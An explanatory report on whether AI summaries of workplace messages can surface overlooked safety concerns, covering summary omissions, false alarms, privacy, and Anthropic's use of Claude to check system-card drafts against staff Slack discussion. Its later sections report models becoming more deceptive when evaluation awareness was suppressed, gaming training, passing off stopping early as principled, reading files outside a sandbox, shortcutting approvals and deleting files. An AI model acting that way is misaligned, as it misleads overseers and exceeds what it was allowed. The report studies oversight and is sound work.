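Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in a public thread that as the problem became clear, a colleague pointed out on Slack that the team seemed to have forgotten some data. The colleague worked on finetuning, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. The data, labelled "sysprompt_harmful", had been ready in advance. Bowman attributed the problem at least in part to a typo in a configuration file and said it "could have been a really serious issue". According to Anthropic's account of its tests,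 quoted in *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, the missing set was the only finetuning data that included harmful system prompts. Restoring it largely fixed the problem, according to the company's statement in Fortune (2025).

This case resembles the example of the mislabelled test, in that one person spotted a mundane mistake and the warning was a short message in a workplace chat. But the colleague did not withhold the warning. The case shows that important safety information at an AI developer can appear in a passing remark on Slack, but not that such remarks go unheeded. Bowman does not say whether the channel was private or who else was reading it.

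Until the colleague noticed the omission, there was probably no message about it for a tool to summarise. The evidence was in the configuration file and the unused data. A tool that could read both might have caught the mistake earlier by comparing the data the team had prepared with the data the training run used. That would be an automated check of the work, and would not depend on anyone having a concern.

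### Finding the message before the accident

Someone who reads Rocha's emails today knows that Columbia's wing failed. By January 2003, NASA had for years seen foam hit shuttles that then landed safely. It justified continuing to fly by arguing that in 112 missions foam had never caused damage that threatened a flight. If a tool had flagged every worried email about foam on those missions, managers would have seen a long run of false alarms before Columbia launched.

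The volume of records makes such concerns harder to find. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure collected roughly 600,000 pages for its investigation, from Boeing, the regulator, airlines and other sources. The release that caused the outrage was about 150 pages, equivalent to one page in 4,000, and the emails about the sensor would fill only a few. The 600,000 pages were already a selection, much of it supplied in response to investigators' requests. A tool reading everything Boeing's staff wrote in June 2016 would have had to process far more material, without being told to look for MCAS.

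Investigators also rarely publish chat logs from aircraft programmes that had no accidents. Engineers on those programmes may well call their colleagues clowns and complain about impossible schedules and managers who don't listen. Without those messages for comparison, nobody can say how much more common such complaints are before a disaster. The well-known cases also overrepresent concerns that were written down. Columbia and the MAX are famous partly because staff left a written record. If staff on another project had shared their doubts only by telephone, investigators would have found less to quote, and the case would seldom be cited in arguments about AI summaries.

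A fairer test would use records from many projects, including ones that went well, and cut each off at a date before anyone knew the outcome. The tool would choose which messages to raise, and people who did not know how the projects ended would judge its choices. They would first need to define success. Nearly every alert about foam before 2003 would count as wrong if the aim is to predict accidents, because the shuttles came home, but many could count as right if the aim is to find concerns that employees really held. Finding those concerns is a more realistic aim for a summary, though the reader would still have to decide which ones matter.

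### Signs of trouble that nobody states

Some researchers have looked for trouble in corporate email without relying on anyone to describe it. They usually use the Enron corpus, roughly half a million messages from about 150 employees of the energy company that collapsed in December 2001. US regulators released the messages after investigating the company. In 2009 the computer scientists Ben Collingsworth and Ronaldo Menezes studied who had written to whom and ignored what the messages said. They counted cliques, groups whose members had all exchanged email directly with one another. The number of cliques jumped from about 100 to almost 800 around a month before the collapse, and people increasingly kept messages within these groups.

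This suggests that a company in crisis can leave a pattern in its email even if nobody writes "we are in trouble", but it is far from a working warning system. Enron is one company, and researchers study it because it failed. Merger talks or a round of layoffs might produce the same cliques. Most of the people in the corpus were fairly senior, so it offers little evidence about what junior engineers tell each other. A manager would learn from a surge in cliques that something was wrong, but not what the problem was.

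Indirect traces in the text itself, such as hedged wording, repeated questions and unanswered messages, are a little more specific. When McCormack forwarded Ham the earlier case for flying despite foam loss, he added that "it kinda says that it will probably be all right". Boeing's engineers asked about faulty sensor data again six months after one of them first raised it. Three days after Columbia's launch, Rocha emailed a manager to ask whether the crew would inspect the wing, and never received an answer.

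Each of these has innocent explanations. People hedge out of politeness or because they aren't sure, and they repeat questions because they missed the first reply. Rocha sent his unanswered email on the Sunday of a holiday weekend, when a manager's silence would hardly have stood out. Threads also stop because people continue the conversation by phone.

When dropped safety concerns are rare, the lack of a reply is only weak evidence that a thread contains one. Suppose that one thread in 1,000 contains a dropped concern, and that 60% of those threads end without a reply, compared with 30% of all others. Out of 100,000 threads, 60 with a dropped concern would end without a reply, and so would 29,970 others. An unanswered thread would be twice as likely as the average thread to contain a dropped concern, but the chance would still be only about one in 500.

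Investigators draw conclusions from indirect traces, usually with other supporting evidence. On 22 January 2003 Pam Madera, Rocha's co-chair, sent out an agenda that included the "Need/Rationale for Mandatory Viewing" of the damage. Her earlier agenda had not used the word "mandatory". Investigators inferred that she knew managers had turned down the pictures and expected to have to argue for them. They also knew that a manager had told her NASA would seek pictures only for a "mandatory need". From the agenda alone, they could not have ruled out that the change was only a choice of words.

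A stated concern is also easier to check. If the engineer writes that a test used last week's model, a manager can open the release file and compare the version numbers. If a tool reports only that the engineer "seems uneasy" about the release, the manager has nothing to look up and must ask the engineer. An inferred concern can be a reason to ask, but the engineer may have been uneasy about something else or not uneasy at all.

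## What an AI summary keeps and what it drops

Suppose the manager can read the channel containing the engineer's remark about the mislabelled test, and the software has passed the whole thread to the language model. The model must reduce several thousand words to a few sentences, so it will omit most of the thread. The third premise holds only if the summary includes the remark.

### Omissions

The best measurements come from hospitals, because doctors can check a summary against the patient's chart. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and five hallucinations, or statements the chart didn't support. In an earlier review of emergency department summaries by GPT-4, a much older model, 47% had omissions and 42% had hallucinations. The two reviews counted errors differently, but the comparison suggests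 that newer models invent less and still leave things out.

Lin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, summarise 25 hospital stays. For each stay, their software picked out the ten sentences in the notes that looked most important and were missing from the summary. On average, 5.6 of the ten were meaningful omissions according to at least one of two doctors. Requiring only one doctor to agree is a lenient standard, but the doctors reviewed only ten sentences per stay, so there may have been other omissions.

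The software had learned what matters from thousands of earlier hospital stays that doctors had summarized themselves. A company has no comparable record of the safety doubts its managers should have heard about. It has years of status reports to managers, but the mum effect made staff reluctant to include bad news in them. Software trained on those reports would learn to leave out doubts about test results.

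Meeting transcripts are closer to workplace chat than medical notes are. *MSRS* (2025) tested how well models summarize information from several meeting transcripts, and supplied all the relevant transcripts so the models didn't have to search for them. Reviewers found that 60% of the GPT-4o summaries they examined left out several minor details. An automated quality score for the meeting summaries rose from about 54 out of 100 for GPT-4o to 61 for the newer GPT-5, a smaller gain than for summaries of stories, which rose from 68 to 81.

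Changing how the summary is produced can also help. In *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE*, Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had a model extract and score individual facts before writing the summary, which cut omissions and hallucinations by two points on a five-point scale. With such a method, the engineer's remark would at least get its own line in the list of facts, though a low score could still keep it out of the summary.

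*Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) compared a model's list of the issues at city council meetings with lists by human coders. At three meetings the coders found 63 issues, and the model matched 44 of them. It did worst at a meeting in Compton, where it matched 21 of 35, but several of the issues it missed there were routine items such as payment warrants and requests for closed sessions. The model was reliable on matters of substance, so a summary would probably include a concern that people discuss at length. It might leave out a passing question about a version number, which looks more like a routine item.

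Models can also omit central information. Experts who reviewed AI answers about scientific papers for *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) found some that left out a whole paper. In one case, the answer discussed how much computing a method required but omitted the paper's main point, the exponential growth in combinations of data that caused this requirement.

A reader can rarely tell when a summary has left out a fact. Unlike an invented claim, an omission leaves nothing on the page to check, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. They built 80 pairs of meeting summaries in which one summary lacked a single fact, such as a quantity or a qualification. Given a complete summary and an incomplete one, the best existing detector they tried would pick out the incomplete one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.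 Their own method changes the fact in the transcript and measures whether a language model then assigns the summary a lower probability. It reached 76% to 83%, but only about 60% after they corrected for its sensitivity to changes in wording. The method also requires someone to specify which fact to look for, and a manager who could do that would already know that fact.

### Lone voices and lost caveats

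The engineer is one person in a busy channel, and models tend to represent common views better than rare ones. In the largest of these tests, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 written opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. Models summarised each set, and a separate model rated how well the summary captured each opinion, from 0 to 1. Opinions from people who thought they were in the minority scored lower, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers used software to identify unusual opinions instead, the average gaps were 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by no more than 0.002.

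These gaps are consistent but small, and the scoring model's ratings agreed only moderately with those of human judges. Better models help a little, with overall scores across 18 models ranging from 0.55 for the smallest to 0.62 for GPT-5-Mini. Giving a model more opinions improved its summaries up to about 100 opinions, but adding more after that made little difference.

A summary of safety concerns should not give a view more space because more people hold it, though a summary of public opinion probably should. A report from one engineer who has checked the version number is better evidence than the opinions of 20 colleagues who haven't. The study also found that people who felt they were in the minority often wrote hesitantly, with phrases such as "I'm not sure", as the engineer probably would. This hesitancy may make a model more likely to leave out what they wrote.

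Even when an AI summary includes an uncertain statement, it often presents it as definite. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) had three 2025 models (gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) write handover summaries for other clinicians from 1,200 medical documents with phrases such as "possible pneumonia". The summaries mentioned 50% to 55% of the findings. Of those, only 43% to 46% kept their original level of certainty, while 38% to 42% became definite statements. Overall, fewer than a quarter of the findings appeared in the summaries with their original uncertainty.

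The models may have been right to omit some of the missing findings, and the software that extracted the phrases was right only 82% of the time when people checked it. The three models were also not the most capable of their generation. But their errors overwhelmingly removed doubt rather than adding it.

When a summary drops a caveat, the effect on a safety concern depends on whose caveat it was. If an engineer writes that the results "may be" from last week's model and the summary states that they are, the manager gets a stronger warning than the engineer gave and will probably check. If a colleague replies that the versions are "probably close enough" and the summary calls them equivalent, the concern looks settled. In the Columbia case, the most important words on the way up to Linda Ham were "a lot of uncertainty".

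Models can also state a conclusion more broadly than the evidence supports. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. It counted changes such as turning "did not result in" into "does not", or a finding about some patients into one about patients in general. ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 70B and DeepSeek broadened conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in experts' summaries of the same medical articles.

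Newer models did worse than older ones in that study, except for ChatGPT-4.5, and summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the original texts. All ten models are now well out of date, so the percentages don't describe current models. The type of error is still worth testing for, because safety results have many limits. For example, a summary could turn "it passed in the two scenarios we ran" into "it passes", which is a much stronger claim.

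### How the request changes the answer

A manager who clicks "summarise" relies on someone else's instructions about what matters. Allen and Nyberg's *How Slack AI Processes Billions of Messages to Reduce Information Overload* describes how Slack's engineers tuned thread summaries to give more weight to decisions, action items and messages with many emoji reactions, and less to off-topic or redundant messages. This makes sense for someone catching up after a holiday, but it makes the engineer's remark less likely to appear, because the remark came midway through a thread about something else, led to no action and probably earned no reactions.

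Business objectives in the instructions can also change how a model treats a warning. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) gave eight models the role of an assistant at a fictional manufacturer. Each model read a document with an ambiguous safety signal, such as accidents rising from one to two to four over three quarters. Every document also contained reassurance from an in-house expert, much like the colleague's reply to the engineer. Without a stated objective, the models recommended telling the board in 74.4% of trials. The rate fell to 60.5% when the instructions made maximising profitability the primary objective, although the same instructions warned against missing material risks.

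The models acknowledged the risk in their written reasoning in more than 99% of trials under either set of instructions, but they rated it as less severe when given the profit objective. That objective made OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok-3-Mini over 15 percentage points more likely to dismiss the risk, but it hardly affected Claude Haiku 4.5. Every model escalated clear dangers, such as an immediate fire-safety violation, whatever the objective.

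In a follow-up with four of the models, So found that telling them to maximise growth or efficiency made them about ten points more likely to dismiss a risk. Giving them a safety objective instead of no objective made almost no difference. A company would therefore do better to leave its business goals out of the instructions than to add a sentence about safety. The models So tested judged single documents rather than summarising chat, but a summary involves the same judgment about whether a concern still deserves a mention after someone has offered reassurance.

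Telling a model to be accurate does not reliably prevent overstatement. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of an overly broad conclusion nearly doubled, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Du and colleagues had more success with a specific instruction to keep hedged statements hedged, which cut the share of findings that became definite in handover summaries from about 40% to between 24% and 29%.

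Asking about uncertainty directly may work better still. When Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash single statements and asked how certain each one was, the model chose the right one of five levels 78% of the time. It could recognise most of the doubts it removed when writing a summary. This favours narrow requests over general digests. One could ask a model to list every unresolved doubt about a test, or to compare a safety report with internal discussion, as Anthropic asked Claude to do.

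### Finding hazards in incident records

Hospitals have a similar problem to the engineer's. Staff write down what happened to a patient, including mistakes, but often file no incident report. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* (Trujillo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that over 95% of the safety events documented in medical records never appear in official incident reports.

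They tested whether a model could find such events in 300 ambulance charts of children in cardiac arrest. Pairs of expert physicians had already reviewed each chart for errors with epinephrine, a drug used to restart the heart. GPT 5.4 mini, working from the chart and the clinical guidelines, found 98% of the delays in giving the drug and 90% of the overdoses. Its precision was 66% for delays and 72% for overdoses, so about a third of its alerts were wrong.

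The researchers then restricted the model to extracting facts such as weight, dose and time, and used fixed rules to make the decision. Precision for overdoses rose to 85%, but recall fell to 79%. The paper's abstract and results table give different accuracy figures for this combined system, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

A Swedish study, *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model* (Krifors, Beskow and colleagues, 2026), found closer agreement with human coders. It used o4-mini to classify whether incident reports described medication errors, and the model agreed with two expert pharmacists on 192 of 200 reports. Agreement was lower, at 76.5%, on the stage at which the error happened. In one case, the model mistook the name of a sales catalogue for a drug.

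The instructions needed a lot of work to get that far. With earlier versions, the model's classifications matched the existing human ones only 50% to 75% of the time. The final version included unwritten rules that experienced pharmacists used, and a second prompt that asked for a critique of each answer. A company that wanted a model to recognise doubtful safety tests would likewise need its best testers to explain what makes them doubt a test.

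Good average results can also hide poor performance in some categories. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026) describes a classifier that sorted incidents involving AI systems into types of security risk. People checked 323 of the classifications and found that precision was 93% in the best category and 13% in the worst.

Researchers have also applied models to other kinds of incident report. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) uses reports to a US aviation safety system to generate hazard scenarios. In *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026) asked four models to identify the root causes of 19 radiotherapy incidents. In both cases somebody had already reported the problem, so the ambulance charts are the better comparison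 for a concern that nobody escalated.

Chat is harder to read than any of these records. Someone writing an incident report knows that something went wrong and explains it for readers unfamiliar with it. In chat, the engineer might write only "isn't that last week's?", which makes no sense without the file someone posted an hour earlier. Allen, the Slack engineer, called unstructured conversations among several people the toughest problem in summarising threads.

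Summaries of conversations can also contain errors that summaries of a report by one author cannot. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for classifying errors in dialogue summaries, includes errors about speakers and turns that two earlier schemes left out. If a summary attributed "probably close enough" to the engineer who raised the doubt, it would wrongly show the engineer dismissing it. Trujillo and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 mini raised false alarms when it judged from one fragment of a chart and missed contrary evidence elsewhere. Evidence in chat is scattered over more places, so the results from charts and reports probably overstate how well a model would do on workplace messages.

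### Two thousand false alarms

Real concerns are also much rarer in chat than errors are in ambulance charts. Suppose staff write 200,000 messages a week and 20 of them contain a real safety concern. A tool with 90% recall finds 18. If it wrongly flags 1% of the other messages, it also raises about 2,000 false alerts, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real. Checking them all at two minutes each would take 67 hours a week. If it wrongly flags only 0.1%, it raises about 200 false alerts, one alert in 12 is real, and checking them all would take about seven hours.

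Even a false alert rate of 1% would be better than the medical tools achieved. The figures from Trujillo and colleagues imply that about one chart in eight contained a delay, and that GPT 5.4 mini wrongly flagged roughly 8% of the others. At that rate, 200,000 messages would produce more than 15,000 false alerts. *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record* (Miranti, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the older gpt-4o-mini could detect infections after surgery. The model found every infection but wrongly flagged 31% of the patients without one.

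That tool was still useful because hospital staff would otherwise have reviewed every case, and it reduced their manual screening by 66%. But nobody at a company reads all 200,000 messages now, so every false alert adds work, and people who receive mostly false alerts may stop reading them.

False alerts can arise because a model asked for concerns will usually find some. *Scout* (2025) describes a tool that uses language models to search for evidence in large collections of files. In one example, a model analysed an Enron email about submitting names for a performance review. It listed the email's authoritative and urgent tone under "potential concerns", and it remarked that 2:49 a.m. was an unusual time to send an email.

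Grouping messages by thread can reduce the number of alerts. If the average thread has ten messages, there are 20,000 threads to judge, and wrongly flagging 1% of them gives 200 false alerts instead of 2,000. But the error rate may be higher for threads, because a longer text contains more that could look wrong. If each message independently had a 1% chance of causing a false alarm, nearly 10% of threads would be wrongly flagged, and the total would hardly change. Grouping helps when the rest of the thread explains a message that looked alarming alone. It can also hurt, because a model may treat the matter as closed when "probably close enough" appears below the engineer's question.

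A second check tests only the alerts, more slowly and carefully. The best figures come from software development, where *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports a method that removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms from tools that scan code for bugs. One version of the method kept 86% of the real bugs. The table applies similar figures to the example, with the second check removing 95% of false alerts.

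| False-alarm rate | Second check | Real concerns found | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No | 18 | 2,000 | 1% |
| 1% | Yes | 15 | 100 | 13% |
| 0.1% | No | 18 | 200 | 8% |
| 0.1% | Yes | 15 | 10 | 60% |

In the last row, one person could supervise the tool in less than an hour a week, but it would miss five of 20 concerns. That estimate is optimistic because the method for checking code combined a language model with formal analysis of the program, and chat has no equivalent. A second model that reads only the same thread may also repeat the first one's mistake. The check would be stronger if it could open the release file and compare the version numbers.

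Krifors and colleagues ran their classifying and criticising prompts three times each, and suggested that a person should review a report when the six answers split three to three or four to two. A safety team could do the same with doubtful alerts, though all six answers can agree and still be wrong.

### Privacy and the lone expert

Staff would have less to fear from a tool that reported only what many of them were discussing. Anthropic built such a tool, Clio, to study how people use Claude by turning individual conversations into general themes (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A model first records the topic of each conversation. The software converts these records into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar, and groups the similar ones. A model then gives each group a title and a short description, and the software arranges the groups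 into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

Clio protects privacy at four points. The model that notes each conversation's topic has instructions to omit private information. The software discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The model that describes the groups also has instructions to omit private information, and another model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains some. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from such systems, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of a group that is too small.

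Clio's privacy protections worked well in Anthropic's own tests. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no groups containing private data. Clio also sorted almost 20,000 invented conversations into the right broad categories with 94% accuracy, and it led Anthropic to a network of automated accounts that was producing spam. It costs only about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

But all of these successes involve things that many accounts do. If a company ran its own messages through the same design, all four protections would apply to the engineer's concern. The first note might describe the thread as "preparing a release" and leave out the test. If the note did mention the test, the engineer would be a group of one, which is below the minimum size. A group of nine people on three teams who all distrusted the results would also be too small. Lowering the minimum to five would keep that group but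 still drop the engineer's concern.

The engineer's conversation could pass the size limit if it were placed in a large group about release testing. The group's description would then probably omit the concern, because the model that writes it receives only a random sample and summarizes what the conversations have in common. If the sample is 50 of 500 conversations, there is a nine in ten chance that it excludes the engineer's conversation. Even a larger group might be removed in the final check, because Tamkin and colleagues count information as private if it could identify a business of 15 people, and many teams are smaller than that.

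Lowering the limits would not remove the conflict. When only one expert has noticed a problem, hearing about it is valuable because nobody else has seen it, but for the same reason, anyone who knows the team can work out who the expert is. A company could send broad themes to all its managers and show rare concerns only to a small independent group, but the expert's privacy would then depend on that group's discretion.

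### Mood without a cause

Many companies already use sentiment analysis, software that estimates from people's words whether they feel positive or negative. It can show that a team's mood has fallen after a reorganisation or in the weeks before a release, but the usual objection is that it can't explain why. In Green's *Employee listening* (2026), Robin Erickson of The Conference Board, a business research group, argues that data from Slack can reveal patterns but "can't really tell an organization why those patterns exist". Keyia Burton of the research firm Gartner recommends combining this kind of analysis with direct questions whose answers employers have promised to act on.

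The objection is stronger for safety concerns, because people can raise them calmly, as Boeing's engineers did, so their mood may not drop. Sentiment could still help a safety team decide where to ask questions. If the testers' mood drops a week before a release, the team has good reason to ask them which results they trust.

### A test with planted concerns

A company can measure its tool's recall by planting concerns in the messages, because the testers then know what the tool should find. Reading a random sample is impractical when concerns are rare. With 20 concerns in 200,000 messages, the company would have to read 10,000 messages to expect to find one.

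Testers should plant invented safety concerns in a copy of the message archive, not in live channels, where they could mislead staff about a real product. The concerns could be past incidents at the company, rewritten to fit current projects. They should range from blunt to hesitant, and some should receive a reassuring reply while others receive none. In a few cases, the problem should be visible only when the tool connects two documents, like the Boeing record about pilots' reaction times and the later emails about the sensor. Each concern also needs a harmless counterpart, such as the same question about a test that did use the right version, to show whether the tool recognises the problem or just reacts to questions about versions.

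The planted messages have to sound real. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on invented company records, uses a language model to rate whether a day of Slack messages reads like coworkers talking. A score of two or less out of five, with specific problems, triggers a rewrite. A company could also ask some of its employees to pick out the planted messages. If they can do it from the style alone, the tool might too.

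The testers should then use the tool as managers do, with a plain request for the week's news, and compare the result with the answer to a pointed question about doubtful test results. They should run each request several times and in several wordings. For every concern, they should record whether the software fetched it, whether the ranking models selected it and whether the summary mentioned it. A mention should count only if someone who has read only the summary can name what needs checking, so "Some questions came up about test results" would not count.

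The number of planted concerns also matters, because a small test gives only a rough estimate of recall. If the tool finds 18 of 20 planted concerns, its true recall for concerns of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. If it finds 180 of 200, the range narrows to between 85% and 94%. Precision needs a separate test because the testers chose how many concerns to plant. Reviewers would run the tool on the original archive and judge each alert.

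The people who write planted concerns know they are describing a danger, but the engineer was not sure there was one. The writers can also plant only problems they have thought of. A high score would therefore be closer to an upper limit on the tool's recall than to an estimate of its recall on real messages.

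## Anthropic's test: Claude compares safety reports with internal discussion

Anthropic has run the closest public trial of this idea. With each major model, it publishes a system card describing the model's abilities and safety tests. One part of the card, the alignment assessment, covers whether the model deceives people, cooperates with misuse or acts against its users' intentions. For at least six cards between April and September 2026, Anthropic gave a Claude model a near-final draft of this part and access to staff discussion on Slack, then asked it whether the draft misrepresented that discussion or left out important concerns. Each card included Claude's answer.

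Claude compares a draft public report with the messages of the people who did the work. A concern can surface if staff discussed it and the draft omits or understates it. This comparison is narrower than a summary of everything that worries staff.

### The instructions and the access

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May, includes the full instructions. Its alignment section is 73 pages long. The reviewer was Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners. It could read many of the company's Slack channels, which Anthropic says contained the vast majority of the discussion of the assessment. It could also direct subagents, which are other AI agents that each do part of a job.

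Anthropic asked the model to compare the draft with internal discussion and look for material misrepresentations, missing concerns and other important shortcomings, but not typos. It also asked for a short opinion it could publish. Like the card, the opinion was not supposed to disclose competitively sensitive information, draw undue attention to ways of misusing the model, or make claims Anthropic had not substantiated well enough to stand behind. Anthropic wrote that, within those limits, it preferred to be as transparent as it could.

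Under the rule about substantiation, the model could reasonably leave the example engineer's doubt out of the published opinion, because a doubt that nobody has checked is unsubstantiated. The model could still tell Anthropic about it privately.

A reviewer can find false statements by searching Slack for anything that contradicts each claim in the draft. To find omissions, it has to pick out the messages that express an important concern, then check whether the draft covers them. Picking out those messages requires the same judgment as writing an ordinary summary. But channels about testing a model should contain many real concerns, so false alarms are less of a problem than they would be in a scan of the whole company's chat.

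Anthropic also told the model not to read or rely on discussion of earlier reviews, and named places where it might come across such "spoilers". Without this instruction, the model found its review of the previous card, for Claude Opus 4.7, and wrote something very similar instead of starting from scratch. Any tool that reads a company's messages could have this problem, because staff will discuss its last report in the same channels.

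The practice seems to have begun with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, published nine days earlier, has no such review.

### What the model criticised

All six reviews found the draft broadly fair, though the first was one of the most pointed. *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026), a commentary that quotes the review at length, reports that Mythos Preview found the draft disclosed the three issues staff had discussed most. But the review added that staff had assembled the assessment "under real time pressure", that its authors would have liked more time to resolve open questions, and that there was less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models. It advised readers to weigh the conclusions with this in mind.

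Outsiders could not have learned about the time pressure from the test results, and authors have little reason to volunteer it. The open questions were mainly about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal signals of this recognition in Opus 4.7, the model became more deceptive. So the review reported real doubts from the people closest to the work. It is weaker evidence that AI can surface concerns that staff do not escalate, because nothing suggests that the authors had kept these doubts from their managers.

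Mythos Preview also noted that some of the summary points at the top of the section were "milder" than the detailed findings below or the language researchers had used during the work. The commentary quotes a similar contrast elsewhere in the card. In the body, Anthropic called the deception results "moderately concerning" because some of the model's honesty might depend on test-like conditions. The executive summary reported a slightly larger increase in deception than in earlier models, described the effect as modest, and did not use the word "concerning". An executive who read only the summary would be in much the same position as Linda Ham, who heard a short spoken version of the foam analysis.

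Comparing a report with chat is a good way to find this kind of softening, because the blunter version already exists in writing. But the blunter version isn't always more accurate, since researchers may use strong words on the day they find a problem and milder ones after studying it. Anthropic reports in the card for Claude Sonnet 5 that Mythos Preview's review again found public wording gentler than the internal version, and considered it "within normal authorial discretion".

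One criticism of the Opus 4.8 draft closely resembles the example of the mislabelled test. The draft made a claim based on transcripts from late in training, and Mythos Preview recommended that Anthropic confirm it had checked the version it was about to release. In July a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, flagged inconsistent references to snapshots, versions saved at different points in training, in the draft of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic does not report whether an employee had raised either point on Slack or the reviewing model had noticed it from the draft alone. Either would be useful, but only a point that an employee had already raised would count as a surfaced concern.

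Some criticisms were about the limits of the tests. During training, Opus 4.8 speculated more and more about how its work would be graded. The draft concluded that this had not affected the model's outward behaviour, but Mythos Preview pointed out that no test looked specifically for training-gaming, in which a model aims to score well in training instead of doing what its trainers intend.

The same review asked Anthropic to connect two pieces of evidence more explicitly. The section on feedback from early users described how Opus 4.8 sometimes stopped work early and presented this as a principled limitation. A separate section on the model's internals included analysis suggesting that it was aware of taking a shortcut.

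The clearest omissions came in July. Mythos 5 wrote that the Opus 5 draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaved when directing other AI agents, although internal reports and early measurements suggested that it could pass on their claims without checking them. Mythos 5 also wrote that the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them, which staff had measured.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) contains the most detailed exchange. Mythos 5 wrote that its reservations were about which findings the draft included, not their accuracy. One concerned an incident in which the model had read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment where it was supposed to work. Staff had grouped this incident with two other observations that the card covered only in aggregate. Mythos 5 also noted that the draft left out a borderline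 test result and some known gaps in the tests.

The review in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the least critical. Mythos Preview wrote that every substantive concern it had found in the internal record appeared in the draft. It noted only that the draft did not cover every problem fixed during development, withheld some competitively sensitive details and did not explain the decisions behind some of the model's regressions. It also mistakenly referred to "my alignment properties", as if it were the model under assessment, and Anthropic pointed out the error in a caption.

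### What Anthropic changed

The table shows how Anthropic answered each review in print.

| Model assessed, 2026 | Reviewer | Main reservations | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, April | Mythos Preview | Milder summary, time pressure, open questions, thin evidence from use | Broadly agreed |
| Opus 4.8, May | Mythos Preview | No test for training-gaming, unconnected evidence, a claim to check | Broadly reasonable; would like better measurements of training-gaming |
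| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Mythos Preview | Fixed problems, sensitive details and reasons for decisions left out | Broadly reasonable, but perhaps too warm in tone |
| Sonnet 5, June | Mythos Preview | A pattern of shortcutting approvals and some regressions missing from the text | A note on how the model revised its review |
| Opus 5, July | Mythos 5 | Multi-agent behaviour missing, retractions understated | Broadly reasonable; plans new tests |
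| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September | Mythos 5 | Two observations reported only in aggregate, a borderline result and test gaps left out | Agreed with the broad conclusions, defended each omission |

The answer on Opus 4.7 comes from All Things How, a technology site. Most of the answers are short, and it is hard to tell what changed in the drafts. Only the Opus 5 review explicitly mentions changes, ending, "We made revisions in response to this review." Mythos 5 suggested that sentence. Anthropic took responsibility for it by printing it, but did not list the revisions.

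Readers can compare some published passages with the criticisms. The key findings on Opus 4.8 still state that speculation about grading did not lead to more unwanted behaviour, and they don't mention that a test for training-gaming was missing. The printed review and Anthropic's reply do disclose this, and in the reply Anthropic agrees that better measurements would be ideal. The published list of staff feedback on Opus 5 begins with overconfident claims, "often followed by theatrical retractions", but does not include the internal measurements that Mythos 5 had mentioned.

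The criticism about multi-agent behaviour may have had an effect. In July, Anthropic said it planned to include multi-agent settings in future assessments. Less than six weeks later, it acknowledged in the card for Fable 5.1 that its main automated audit still had relatively thin coverage of them.

In the same card, Anthropic said that the two other observations came from outside partners, whose approval it needed before describing them, and that it considered both less concerning than the sandbox incident. It had left out the borderline result because it was within statistical noise. The gaps mainly concerned behaviours too rare to measure well with any feasible number of tests. These reasons are plausible, but readers can't judge the two observations without knowing what they were.

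### Casual reports as evidence

Anthropic also uses staff's remarks about a model more directly, by having employees and outside pilot users try early versions before a release and tracking what they report about the model's character and alignment. For Opus 4.8, the recurring complaints were that it was overconfident and argumentative about facts, hesitated or stopped too early, refused requests in a bad tone, mildly flattered users, and deleted files when the need to do so was debatable. It also had a strange habit of telling users to go to bed.

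Anthropic used these reports as a check on its formal tests. It wrote that some feedback did not match the trends it had measured, but that none importantly contradicted the overall picture. It does not say which complaints disagreed with the measurements. It also does not say how many people made each complaint, so a reader can't tell a widespread problem from something a few people noticed.

Formal tests are better evidence than casual reports of how often a known behaviour occurs, because people remember striking cases and each person sees only their own work. Casual reports are more useful for finding behaviours that nobody thought to test. For example, a test designer would probably not think to write a scenario in which the model tells someone to go to bed.

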